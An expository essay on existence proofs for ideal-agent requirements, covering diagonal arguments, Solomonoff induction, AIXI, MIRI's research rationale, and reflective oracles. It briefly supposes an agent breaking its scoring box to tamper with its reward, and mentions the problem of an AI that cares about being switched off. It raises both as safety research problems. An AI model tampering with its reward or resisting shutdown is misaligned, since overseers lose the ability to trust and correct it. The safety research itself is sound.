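# Existence Proofs as Consistency Checks on Requirements for Ideal Agents

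## What it means to show that a list of requirements can be met together

Researchers in decision theory, logic and artificial intelligence often study idealized agents, which are reasoners with unlimited time and memory, and sometimes with powers that no computer could have. They usually start from a list of properties that a good reasoner should have, called desiderata, such as learning from whatever evidence arrives or predicting other reasoners correctly. Each desideratum can look harmless even when nothing could have them all, so an early question is whether they are jointly satisfiable, meaning that at least one object has every property on the list. An existence proof is a proof that such an object exists, whether or not anyone could build or run it, and an impossibility theorem is a proof that none does.

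Much of the recent discussion is about two existence proofs. The first, from 2015, shows that there can be reflective oracles, which are randomizing devices that answer questions about programs able to consult them. The second, from 2016, shows that there can be logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Reflective oracles are uncomputable, and the known logical inductor is far too slow to use. The value of such proofs depends on exactly what they claim, and the form of the claim comes from an older part of mathematics.

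### Consistency by example

In 1899 the mathematician David Hilbert published axioms for geometry and set out to prove that no contradiction follows from them. He did this by building an example, since there are infinitely many deductions and nobody can check them one by one. He read "point" as a pair of numbers (x, y) and "line" as a triple (u, v, w) with u and v not both zero, and he let the point lie on the line when ux + vy + w = 0. Under this reading the axioms are true statements about numbers. If the axioms led to a contradiction, the same deductions would produce one in arithmetic, because deduction does not depend on what "point" and "line" mean. Logicians call a structure that makes a set of axioms true a model of them, and giving a model is the standard way to prove axioms consistent.

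The logician Gottlob Frege, who disagreed with Hilbert on most related questions, wrote to him that the only way he knew to show that properties are consistent was "to point to an object that has all those properties" (quoted in Dean 2020, *On consistency and existence in mathematics*). In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved a converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some" applied to individual things. He showed that every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model.

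Hilbert's proof is relative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frege-Hilbert Controversy* (2007) explains, it shows that geometry is consistent if the theory of the real numbers is. An existence proof for an ideal reasoner relies on ordinary mathematics in the same way, which is not much of a worry. Frege's objection, that reinterpreting the words changes the subject, is more serious. The encyclopedia illustrates it with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". Both are true if "Jones" refers to the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12". Yet nobody has a nightmare without dreaming. An existence proof shows that the conditions can be met together as written. If the formula leaves out part of what its author meant, an object can satisfy it without meeting the intended requirements.

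Arrow's theorem is the best-known case of requirements that cannot be met together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) states that, with more than two alternatives, no procedure for combining individual rankings can at once accept every possible set of rankings, always return a collective ranking, respect unanimity, avoid a dictator, and settle each pair of alternatives by people's preferences between those two alone. Anyone who wants a procedure must therefore give up at least one of these requirements, and the same encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* notes that commentators have questioned how innocuous Arrow's requirements were.

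### A predictor with four requirements

A smaller example shows both outcomes and needs no voting theory. Consider programs that take no input and output 0 or 1 if they ever stop. A predictor is a device that receives the text of such a program and answers 0 or 1. Here are four requirements for a predictor.

1. It always answers.
2. It is deterministic: the same program gets the same answer every time.
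3. It is always right: if the program stops, the answer equals the program's output.
4. It covers programs that consult it, meaning programs with an instruction that sends a text to the predictor and reads the answer.

Write P(M) for the predictor's answer about program M, and consider this program, D:

```
D:  if P(D) = 1, output 0
    otherwise, output 1
```

D can refer to its own text because a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that such programs exist. The fourth condition ensures that the predictor covers D, and the first ensures that P(D) is 0 or 1, so D gets its answer and stops. The second ensures that D gets the same answer anyone else would, and the third ensures that this answer equals D's output. But D outputs 1 − P(D), so P(D) = 1 − P(D), which is false for both 0 and 1.

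This is the diagonal argument. A program that queries P about itself and then does the opposite of what P predicts shows that P is not a perfect predictor. The argument does not assume that P is a program, so it also applies if P is an oracle, an imaginary device that returns answers by no stated mechanism. Extra computing power therefore does not help. The four requirements cannot all be met together, but any three can, though some of the resulting predictors are much more interesting than others.

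A predictor that is not required to always answer can work by simulation. It runs M and reports what M outputs, so any answer it gives is correct. On D, however, it never answers, because D calls the predictor on D, which runs D again, and so on without end. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes the same regress in Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match and the second if they differ. If each player has the other's source code and runs it to see what the other will do, neither ever moves. The paper cites the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that such a machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

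If the predictor doesn't have to be right every time, it can answer 0 to everything. It is then deterministic, always answers and covers every program, but it is wrong about every program that outputs 1, including D. A more sophisticated predictor would do better on most programs, but as long as it is deterministic and always answers, it will be wrong about its own version of D. The constant predictor also shows that a weak list of desiderata is easy to satisfy, so an existence proof is only as interesting as its requirements are hard to meet.

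The fourth condition can also be dropped. A halting oracle determines, for any ordinary program, whether the program ever stops. A predictor with a halting oracle first checks whether M stops. If M does, the predictor runs it and reads off the output; if not, the predictor can give any answer. This is a perfect deterministic predictor of ordinary programs. D is not an ordinary program, because it consults a predictor that contains a halting oracle, and the oracle does not cover such machines. A stronger oracle would cover them, but not machines that consult the stronger oracle. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the resulting hierarchy, in which no type of machine can determine whether every machine of its own type stops.

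If the predictor may toss coins, D's output depends on those tosses and is no longer fixed, so "right" needs a new meaning. One option is to require the predictor to answer 1 about a machine M if M outputs 1 with probability above one half, and 0 if that probability is below one half, with either answer allowed at exactly one half. Suppose the predictor answers 1 about D with probability x, tossing afresh each time. D then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is above one half, 1 − x is below one half, so the predictor must always answer 0, which contradicts x being above one half. The symmetric argument rules out an x below one half. At x = 1/2, D outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so either answer is allowed and the requirement is met. The equation x = 1 − x therefore has a solution when x can be any probability, although it has none when x must be 0 or 1.

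However, the predictor is now right only about D's odds, not about what D will do on a given run. Someone who used the predictor to bet on D's next output would win half the time. Whether that still counts as perfect prediction depends on the purpose of the third desideratum. The existence proof for reflective oracles shows that a single device could treat all such programs consistently at once, which one well-behaved answer about D does not show.

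### Three strengths of "possible"

Calling a list of requirements satisfiable may mean only that some mathematical object meets it, or, more strongly, that a program does, or, more strongly still, that a program someone could actually run does. Computability theory provides finer distinctions between these levels of strength.

A function is uncomputable if no program returns its value for every input, the classic example being the halting oracle. A program can still converge on the values of some uncomputable functions by repeatedly revising its answer. A function f is limit-computable if there is a program φ such that φ(x, k) approaches f(x) as the number of steps k grows. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare φ to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time to give its current answer. That answer will be close to f(x) if the program has run long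 enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

The perfect predictor of ordinary programs can be computed only in the limit. Run a program M for k steps. If it has stopped, report its output; otherwise, report 0. As k increases, the report changes at most once and then stays correct. But if the report is 0 because M is still running, M may never stop, or it may later output 1.

Further up the scale, a function is computable if some program always finishes with the right value, however long that takes. It is computable in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible", though this is generous, since it includes programs that take n¹⁰⁰ steps on an input of length n, which are useless in practice. A version of the predictor exists at this level too. It has to be correct only for programs that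 stop within n² steps, where n is the length of the program, and it simulates each program for that long. D has to wait for the simulation before it outputs anything, so it takes more than n² steps and the requirement doesn't cover it. As with the halting oracle, the predictor succeeds because it has more computing power than the programs it covers.

Leike and Hutter posit, without proof, that any ideal of a perfect agent must at least be limit-computable. Their reason is that a regular computer cannot even approximate an ideal that isn't, which would make the ideal useless as a guide to practical research.

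### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The ideal reasoners that set the standard in this field have the same blind spot as the halting-oracle predictor. The first is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as a general method for predicting a sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are programs, and shorter programs get more weight. In symbols, the prior probability that the sequence begins with the string x is

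M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. To predict, one takes the probability of the continuation given what has appeared so far. If the data come from any computable source, the method makes at most E + O(√E) errors in expectation, where E is the number made by a predictor that knows the source. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove M uncomputable by a diagonal argument. Suppose a program computed it. Then another program could output, at each step, whichever bit M rates as no more likely than the other. M would give the first t bits of that sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero. But the sequence comes from a program, that program has some fixed positive weight in the sum, and so M's probability for the sequence can never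 fall below a fixed positive number.

M is uncomputable, so a Solomonoff predictor does not consider worlds that contain a Solomonoff predictor. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, attribute this problem to programs that loop forever. The method must return a prediction even when one of its hypotheses never halts, so it needs a halting oracle, and a halting oracle works only for machines that don't have one. They also consider a weaker oracle, which reports a program's output if there is one and may give any answer if the program loops, but D defeats this oracle too.

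Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends the idea from prediction to action. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, calculates the average total reward from each course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI is also uncomputable, but the environments it considers are computable. Demski and Garrabrant therefore call it "dualistic", meaning that the agent stands outside its world and is made of more powerful stuff. Two AIXIs playing Matching Pennies would each face an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes. Their predictions can still be good, since AIXI's predictive losses stay bounded relative to any computable predictor even when the true environment is missing from its hypotheses. But the known optimality results for its actions assume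 that the true environment is among them.

### Existence without uniqueness, an algorithm or an approximation

An existence proof shows that at least one object meets the requirements, but not how many others do. Hilbert's geometry shows how much those objects can differ. Dean describes two number systems that both satisfy Hilbert's axioms of incidence, order, congruence and parallels. The smaller contains the numbers reachable from 1 by arithmetic and the operation √(1 + x²), while the larger allows the square root of any non-negative number. Two overlapping circles always cross in the larger system, but in the smaller they can pass through each other without sharing a point. Someone who knew only that the axioms had a model could not tell whether overlapping circles always cross in it. The definition of AIXI leaves a milder gap of this kind, since it allows either action when two are equally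 good.

An object can also be computable without anyone knowing an algorithm for it. Suppose AIXI lives for exactly m steps. Only finitely many policies differ over those steps, so the best one is a finite table, and some program prints it, even if nobody knows which. Leike and Hutter therefore ask whether a single program could take m as input and return the right policy. For at least some choices of the underlying universal machine, no such program exists.

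Approximation also needs its own proof. On Hutter's original definition, AIXI is not even limit-computable. Leike and Hutter give two reasons. Detecting a tie between actions is hard, even though choosing between tied actions is easy, and the original formula for long-run value assumes that the agent survives forever. They fix the first problem by accepting any agent whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best, and the second by rewriting the formula. The resulting agent is limit-computable. Its program eventually settles on near-optimal choices, but there is no general bound on how long that takes, so its choice after a day of computing may still be bad.

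## The argument for solving a problem in principle first

Nobody can build the ideal agents described so far, and programs that approximate them may take too long to run. Nate Soares, in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Unbounded analysis*, use the history of computer chess to argue that these agents are still worth studying. Both are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on making advanced AI safe.

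### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

In April 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He argued, correctly, that a person was hiding inside, partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess. In a passage that the website History of Information reprints, he compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating engine. Poe argued that a mechanism can carry out a calculation because each step follows from the one before. In chess, he thought, no move necessarily follows from the position, and even if the machine's own moves were fixed, an opponent with free will would keep interrupting them. He concluded that the Turk must be "regulated by mind, and by nothing else", and thought one could prove this mathematically.

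A chess position does not determine the next move, as Poe said, but a machine does not need to know which reply its opponent will choose if it can consider them all. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes how. The machine lists every legal move, every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on until each line of play ends, as it must because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. It scores each final position +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won, then works backwards to score the earlier positions. Each earlier position gets the highest score among the positions one move later if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. When the machine has scored every position it can reach with its next move, it plays a move that leads to the best score for its side.

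No computer could finish this calculation. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 10³ ways to play a move and a reply, and 10¹²⁰ ways to play a game of 40 moves. He wrote that a computer checking one line of play per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures give about 10¹⁰⁶. The computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 47 years after Shannon's paper. As *Unbounded analysis* notes, the win required several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

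A person with Poe's understanding could not have written even a slow chess program, because he did not know what work the program had to do. From this, Soares concludes that people who can't say how they would write a program for an arbitrarily large computer are probably not ready to design a practical program. Yudkowsky says, more strongly, that such people are in some sense confused about the nature of the problem.

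The history does not fit this lesson neatly. Shannon's own objection to Poe was that he assumed a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally, and so took the Turk's defeats as evidence of a human operator. Shannon also mentions a working chess machine, built by Leonardo Torres y Quevedo in 1914, that played king and rook against king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved. It followed explicit rules for this one easy ending, and it worked despite the opponent's free will, which Poe thought would defeat any mechanism. A practical solution to part of a problem can therefore come before anyone publishes a method for the whole. Shannon did not dwell on perfect play either. He wanted a program that played tolerably well, and he went straight on to how one might write it.

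### What brute force could and could not solve

Soares calls exhaustive methods like Shannon's "brute force", and in *MIRI's Approach* he divides the open problems of AI by whether anyone knows how to solve them this way. For some problems, people know a solution that would work with unlimited computation and lack only a practical one. For others, nobody knows a solution even with unlimited computation. He admits that the division is rough. He says that most AI researchers work on the first kind of problem, while MIRI works on the second.

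Brute force would solve image recognition. The task could be posed by an indestructible box that displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI, whose hypotheses about the box were all the programs up to some length, would learn to answer well. It would not need to understand its hypotheses, because it would only use the score each one predicts. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best-scoring plan would probably involve breaking it open and tampering with the score.

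Suppose someone has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program receives no score from outside, so it has to examine its hypotheses and count the diamond in the futures they predict. But those hypotheses are arbitrary programs, with no labelled part that stands for carbon atoms. Soares wrote that nobody yet knew how to build hypotheses with such a part, or how to keep the label accurate when the machine switched from describing the world in atoms to describing it in protons, neutrons and electrons.

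A restatement of a problem can look like a solution in principle. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who writes that an ideal chess program plays the move with the greatest ideal goodness, and who represents ideal goodness with a Greek letter but doesn't say what determines it. A programmer who tried to implement this would get stuck at that letter. The test in *Unbounded analysis* is whether one can write pseudo-code that would run on a large enough computer. A reflective oracle fails this test because it is uncomputable, although Yudkowsky's definition of unbounded analysis also allows for devices more powerful than any computer. It still differs from the Greek letter, because its inventors stated exactly what conditions it must meet and proved that something meets them, and such a proof can partly substitute for a program when none can be written.

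Soares's division depends on what people know, so we can't use it to determine which problems have solutions. If nobody knows a brute-force method for a problem, there may be none, or nobody may have found one yet. An impossibility theorem about a list of requirements shows that no method can meet them all. An existence proof shows that the requirements are consistent, but if the object it describes is uncomputable, there may still be no program that meets them.

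### The argument in four premises

Most of this version of the argument comes from the writings of Soares and Yudkowsky, though neither sets it out as a numbered list.

1. Anything that meets a list with limited computation would still meet it if computation were unlimited. So if nothing can meet the list, there is no practical solution.
2. Requirements about reasoning over one's equals do not become easier with more computation.
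3. Before the existence proof, there was real doubt that anything could meet the list.
4. An approximation to something that cannot work will probably not work either.

The conclusion is that the proof removes a reason to abandon the list and shows which version of it is consistent.

The first premise holds as long as the list of requirements stays the same, but people often change the list when they turn from ideal agents to real ones. The contrary program D from the previous section rules out a perfect deterministic predictor of every program that consults it, but not one limited to programs that stop within a set time. A proof that a broad requirement is impossible therefore doesn't rule out the narrower one that a practical system needs.

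The premise also doesn't show how to get from a solution in principle to a practical one. Requiring speed adds another desideratum, and the new list may or may not be satisfiable. Shannon compares chess with Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. Perfect play exists in both. In Nim, a player can find it by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 become 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so the next player to move is in a losing position. By 1950 someone had built a machine that played Nim perfectly. Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and doubted that anyone would ever find one. Someone who knew only that perfect play exists in both games could not have told which would be easy to mechanize.

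### Reasoning about equals

Chess is a misleading example for the second premise, because enough computation would solve it, even against an identical machine. Shannon's program assumes its opponent will make the reply that is worst for it, so it never has to predict which reply the opponent will make. Players of Matching Pennies do have to predict each other, and if each tries to do this by simulating the other, the simulation never finishes, however fast the machines are.

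Yudkowsky finds the same difficulty in an agent that designs its own successor. If each agent in the line checks its successor by simulating it exactly, each must be larger than the one it designs. Each generation would then be weaker than the last, even if all of them were given more memory.

Where this premise holds, we learn more from a solution that uses unlimited computation than from the corresponding result about chess, because lack of computation was not the only difficulty. But the premise holds for a fairly narrow group of requirements. Extra computation helps an agent that has more of it than the things it reasons about. The diamond problem would be hard even in a universe with no other agents, because the difficulty is to say what the machine should count.

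Uncertainty about mathematics is a problem only for a reasoner that cannot make every deduction. An agent with a halting oracle could find out whether any given statement has a proof, so it would have little use for probabilities about provable statements. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) accordingly describes the goal as a theory of probabilistic reasoning under deductive limitations. An unbounded solution may use any amount of computing time, but it must still assign probabilities to statements before finding their proofs.

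### How much doubt there was

The value of a possibility proof depends on how likely it seemed beforehand that nothing could meet the requirements. If researchers were already 99% sure that something could, the proof would change few of their plans, but if they were only 50% sure, it might determine whether they continued.

For probabilities of mathematical statements, Soares gives some evidence of real doubt that one method could meet all the requirements. In 2016, MIRI researchers had written two papers, each describing a method that did half of what they wanted. The first method respects logical relations, so that two statements known to exclude each other get probabilities that add up to at most 1, even while nobody knows whether either is true. The second learns from patterns. After seeing many digits of pi, for instance, it should assign the same probability to a distant digit being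 5 as to its being 3. The simple brute-force ways of doing the two appeared to be incompatible, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction.

Older ideal methods had failed too. According to Soares, Solomonoff induction gives probability zero to the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, when given a list of truth values for mathematical sentences. There are infinitely many of these axioms, and the method treats many of them as independent. For example, if each axiom had an independent probability of 0.9, fifty of them together would have a probability of about 0.005, and adding more would bring it closer to zero. A reasoner that gives the axioms probability zero cannot learn what follows from them by assuming they are true.

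This evidence concerns particular methods, and a clash between two methods does not show that a third could not do both jobs. Soares also agrees with a reviewer that probabilistic reasoners would probably avoid the trouble that proof-based agents have in trusting themselves, and he notes that humans manage to trust themselves most of the time. If humans are a rough example of what the researchers wanted, there was never much doubt that it was possible. However, nobody has shown that a human meets any of the formal lists of requirements, so the example supports only a loose version of them.

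The doubt was most reasonable where a diagonal argument had already shown that a similar list of requirements could not be met. For example, no deterministic predictor can be right about the programs that consult it, so there was good reason to wonder whether a randomizing predictor could.

### Approximating the impossible

Soares made the claim about approximation in reply to a reviewer who thought that real agents would rely mostly on heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than on proving theorems. He answered that if the heuristics approximate something that wouldn't work, the approximation "probably won't work too well either". He added that diagonal arguments also apply to systems that aren't based on logic.

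This is false as a general rule. No number is both at least 1 and at most 0.9, but 0.95 misses each condition by only 0.05, which would be good enough for many purposes. Some impossible lists of requirements can be approximated even more closely. No number is both greater than 0 and at most 0, but one millionth meets the first condition and misses the second by only a millionth. People also still hold elections, even though Arrow's theorem shows that every voting procedure fails at least one of his requirements.

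A consistent list, on the other hand, may have no feasible approximation. Suppose that a device must assign each program the number 1 if the program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A halting oracle does this perfectly. If an ordinary program always came within less than one half of the right number, rounding its answers would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So every program is off by at least one half on some input, and a program that always answers one half is never off by more than that. The impossible list for x allowed an error of 0.05, while this satisfiable one forces a worst-case error of at least 0.5 on any program. AIXI, from the previous section, is a less artificial example. Hutter's original definition is valid, but no program converges on the agent it defines.

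Soares's claim is more convincing for agents that meet adversaries, or copies of themselves, than for heuristics in general. An inconsistent list often sets a minimum error that no amount of work can remove, such as the 0.05 for x, and even a small error can lead to large losses if someone else can exploit it repeatedly. For example, a gambler might be willing to pay 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The pair costs him $1.10 but always returns $1, so he loses $100 on a thousand pairs. He can correct his prices because consistent ones exist, but a deterministic predictor cannot correct its error on its own version of D. It will be wrong every time anyone runs D, however accurate it is about everything else.

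An inconsistent list of requirements also doesn't determine what to approximate. Choosing x = 1 meets the lower limit and breaks the upper one by 0.1, x = 0.9 does the reverse, and x = 0.95 splits the error between them. Two engineers working from the same list could build quite different systems without either noticing which requirement they had given up. An existence proof makes that choice explicit, as with the predictor, where "right" had to mean right about the odds. Soares similarly says that designers of heuristics that reason about themselves should know what distinguishes reliable self-reference from the kind that fails.

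So the part of the conclusion about finding a consistent version of the list has better support than the part about not abandoning the list. People can sensibly keep an impossible list as a rough guide, but they need to know that it is impossible and where it has to be relaxed.

### Is possibility the main value?

The 2018 forum post *My take on agent foundations* makes the plainest claim that possibility is what matters most. Its author, who had not discussed the matter with MIRI, writes that the "primary purpose" of the logical induction algorithm is to show that something can satisfy the logical induction criterion, the formal condition that defines a logical inductor. That sets the criterion apart from looser lists of desiderata that perhaps nothing can satisfy. But the author thinks the important part of the work is the criterion rather than the algorithm, so even here the main value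 of the whole result is a new concept. The possibility proof gives people a reason to take that concept seriously.

In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the good of such research comes "mainly from posing understandable problems crisply enough" for people to see that they are open, and after that from the simpler properties of a solution. His example is utility indifference, the problem of designing an AI that does not care whether it is switched off. He says Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely but was still progress, because until then people had only joked about the danger of holding the off switch. A failed proposal does not prove that a solution is possible, so its value must come from something else. Soares also says in *MIRI's Approach* that the point of a formal solution is to develop basic concepts and methods, such as game trees.

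Chess offers a way to test these views, because we can ask how useful the possibility result would have been without the rest. Shannon cites a result, published by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, which implies that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play correctly. He calls this "of the nature of an existence theorem", since no practical method was known for telling which outcome a given position had. A programmer who knew only this result would have had little idea how to begin writing a chess program.

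The search procedure was much more useful. Shannon's practical program also alternates between the machine's best move and the opponent's best reply, but it stops after a few moves and estimates the position by adding up the pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn), with small adjustments for things like weak pawns. In one of his examples, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. But Shannon could not simply reuse the perfect program's scores, because they have only three values and a tiny winning advantage counts as much as checkmate next move. A player who makes mistakes needs to know whether a win is easy or difficult, and perfect scores do not show this.

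Probability theory, another of Soares's examples, is better evidence that showing something is possible can be valuable. He writes that for hundreds of years people who tried to formalize uncertainty argued themselves into paradoxes and contradictions, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject a sound foundation. Finding a consistent set of rules was therefore an achievement in itself, although the useful concepts came with it. Soares also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, whose theory of computation preceded the computers it describes. All his examples are successes, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such work fails.

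"Mainly" is therefore a fair word for a construction that nobody intends to run and that serves chiefly to show that something can satisfy a definition, but it fits everything else that comes with the proof poorly.

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sort the arguments for MIRI's research into four kinds. The most modest is incidental utility, the argument that the work helps with some safety problems, whether or not other work would help more. They cite Wei Dai, who argued that decision theory helps people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. An existence proof can easily be useful in this way.

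Soares, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI have argued that people are confused about what agents and good reasoning are, and have no hope of making advanced AI safe until they are less confused. Rice and Manheim call this argument deconfusion. An existence proof helps by showing that an idea is consistent, though a consistent idea can still be the wrong one. Rice and Manheim also report Richard Ngo's reply that other research, including work on machine learning safety, reduces confusion too.

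A more ambitious hope is a theory precise enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and understand how it works. Abram Demski of MIRI has said he expects this to be possible at some point, though he does not necessarily claim to be working towards it. An even more ambitious hope is a theory that could predict roughly what any agent will do, even one whose inner workings nobody understands. Rice and Manheim found no one at MIRI who argued for this, but John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, told them it is his aim. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things they could never work out in practice from quantum mechanics alone.

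Rice and Manheim point out that to build an agent from the ground up, people need to understand at least one advanced system well enough, whereas to predict arbitrary agents, they need to understand all of them. An existence proof is also an "at least one" claim, but the object it describes may be an uncomputable oracle, and a builder needs something that can run. The proof is a first step towards building, and a necessary one if the agent has to meet the list of requirements. It helps much less with prediction, because showing that one object has a property doesn't show that another system has it. Prediction requires a theorem about everything that meets the requirements, and evidence that the system in question meets them.

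*My take on agent foundations* proposes testing whether a reasoning process could get stuck in an error forever by checking whether it satisfies the logical induction criterion. One reader objected that formal verification is not a key motivation for the work. The reader wrote that the aim is for developers to know what they are doing at all, much as rocket builders need calculus and orbital mechanics.

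Soares values the reuse of proof methods, which Rice and Manheim's classification leaves out. He mentions reflective oracles and Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, as unusual tools used to answer questions in game theory. One question was whether different programs can cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable. Another was whether there is a large class of strategies with a grain of truth, meaning that each player's prior gives some positive probability to what the others actually do. This second question is also about possibility, so the method from one existence proof was used in another.

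MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post by Jessica Taylor on why MIRI's researchers and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, were pursuing different research. Taylor and Christiano had both worked on the reflective-oracle paper. The post lists eighteen intuitions. The ones behind MIRI's approach are mostly about replacing confusion with idealized algorithms, so that designers can explain why an AI does what it does. They do not include the idea that researchers should first check whether their requirements are consistent.

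The closest thing to that idea is an intuition that Taylor attributes to Christiano, who expects almost every technical problem to be either tractable or intractable for a good reason. He therefore alternates between looking for a solution and looking for a reason why there can't be one. Taylor adds that a clearly stated obstruction would show which weaker version of the problem to try next. On this view, impossibility theorems are as useful as existence proofs. But Rice and Manheim report from Taylor's list that Christiano also thinks the details of good reasoning may well be "messy", and they take this as a reason to doubt that a precise theory of it exists. So someone can share the interest in what is possible without expecting it to lead to the theory MIRI was looking for.

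## Self-reference without paradox: reflective oracles

Christiano's habit of alternating between looking for a solution and looking for an obstacle fits the history of the forerunner of reflective oracles. He came to a week-long MIRI workshop with the idea that a formal language might contain probabilities for its own sentences, even though it cannot contain a test of their truth. Yudkowsky writes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), which announced the result, that he, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent the week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help an AI that modifies itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that looked workable. Yudkowsky thought that without some hope of success, they would have produced only more impossibility theorems. So there was real doubt that anything could meet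 this list of requirements.

### A language that contains its own probabilities

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936. In a language that can express arithmetic, we can number the sentences, so that a statement about numbers can also be read as a statement about sentences. Tarski proved that such a language has no formula True that picks out exactly its own true sentences. The diagonal lemma shows that, for any formula, the language has a sentence equivalent to the claim that the formula does not hold of that sentence. If the language had the formula True, it would therefore have a liar sentence G, equivalent to "G is not true", and G would be true if and only if it was not true, which is a contradiction.

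MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. One defines truth for each language in a richer language, which leads to a hierarchy like that of the halting oracles. The other treats some sentences, such as the liar, as neither true nor false. But then the language has no test for which of its sentences are undefined, and many harmless self-referential statements are undefined too.

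Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that mention P. They require P to be coherent, which means there is a probability distribution over models such that P(φ) is the total probability of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P gives contradictions probability 0 and obeys the other laws of probability. P also has to be accurate about its own values. Ideally, it would be certain that P('φ'), the language's own expression for the probability of φ, equals the probability it actually assigns to φ.

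P cannot have exact knowledge of its own values. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%," which is equivalent to P('W') < 0.3. If P(W) is below 0.3, a P with exact self-knowledge assigns probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to W, which contradicts P(W) being below 0.3. If P(W) is 0.3 or more, P assigns probability 1 to W being false, so P(W) = 0, which is also a contradiction.

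The reflection principle that the four authors settled on asks for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

Now P(W) can be 0.3. The principle requires P to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(W) lies in any given open interval around 0.3, such as the one from 0.2999 to 0.3001. Every such interval extends to both sides of 0.3, so P can still assign probability 0.3 to P(W) being below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to its being 0.3 or above. W is the statement that P(W) is below 0.3, so its probability is 0.3, as required. If the principle also covered closed intervals, the paradox would return. The closed interval from 0.3 to 1 contains 0.3, so P would have to assign probability 1 to P(W) being at least 0.3, and therefore probability 0 to W.

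The principle also limits how wrong P can be. If P gives any positive probability to the statement a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b, then P(φ) lies between a and b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some open interval outside that range, and P would assign probability 1 to the statement that it lies there, and so probability 0 to a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b.

The proof that such a P exists starts with any coherent P and lists every true statement of the form a < P('φ') < b. It then takes the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every statement on the list. A P that belongs to its own set satisfies the principle, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The proof gives no way to compute it.

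A reader of the first draft noticed that its main theorem was trivial as stated. The theorem applied the principle only to sentences of the original language, which do not contain P, so a P that takes only the values 0 and 1 could satisfy it. The statement was missing a prime mark, but the proof did cover the larger language. There, values of 0 and 1 are not enough, because a sentence equivalent to "P gives this sentence less than 0.5" must get exactly 0.5. The error is a small instance of Frege's worry about Hilbert's method, that an example can satisfy the stated conditions without satisfying the intended ones.

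The first loss is exactness, because P can be certain that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but the principle does not let it be certain that the probability is exactly 70%. In the discussion under *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a coauthor called this a modest limitation and compared it to programmers' habit of never testing floating-point numbers for exact equality.

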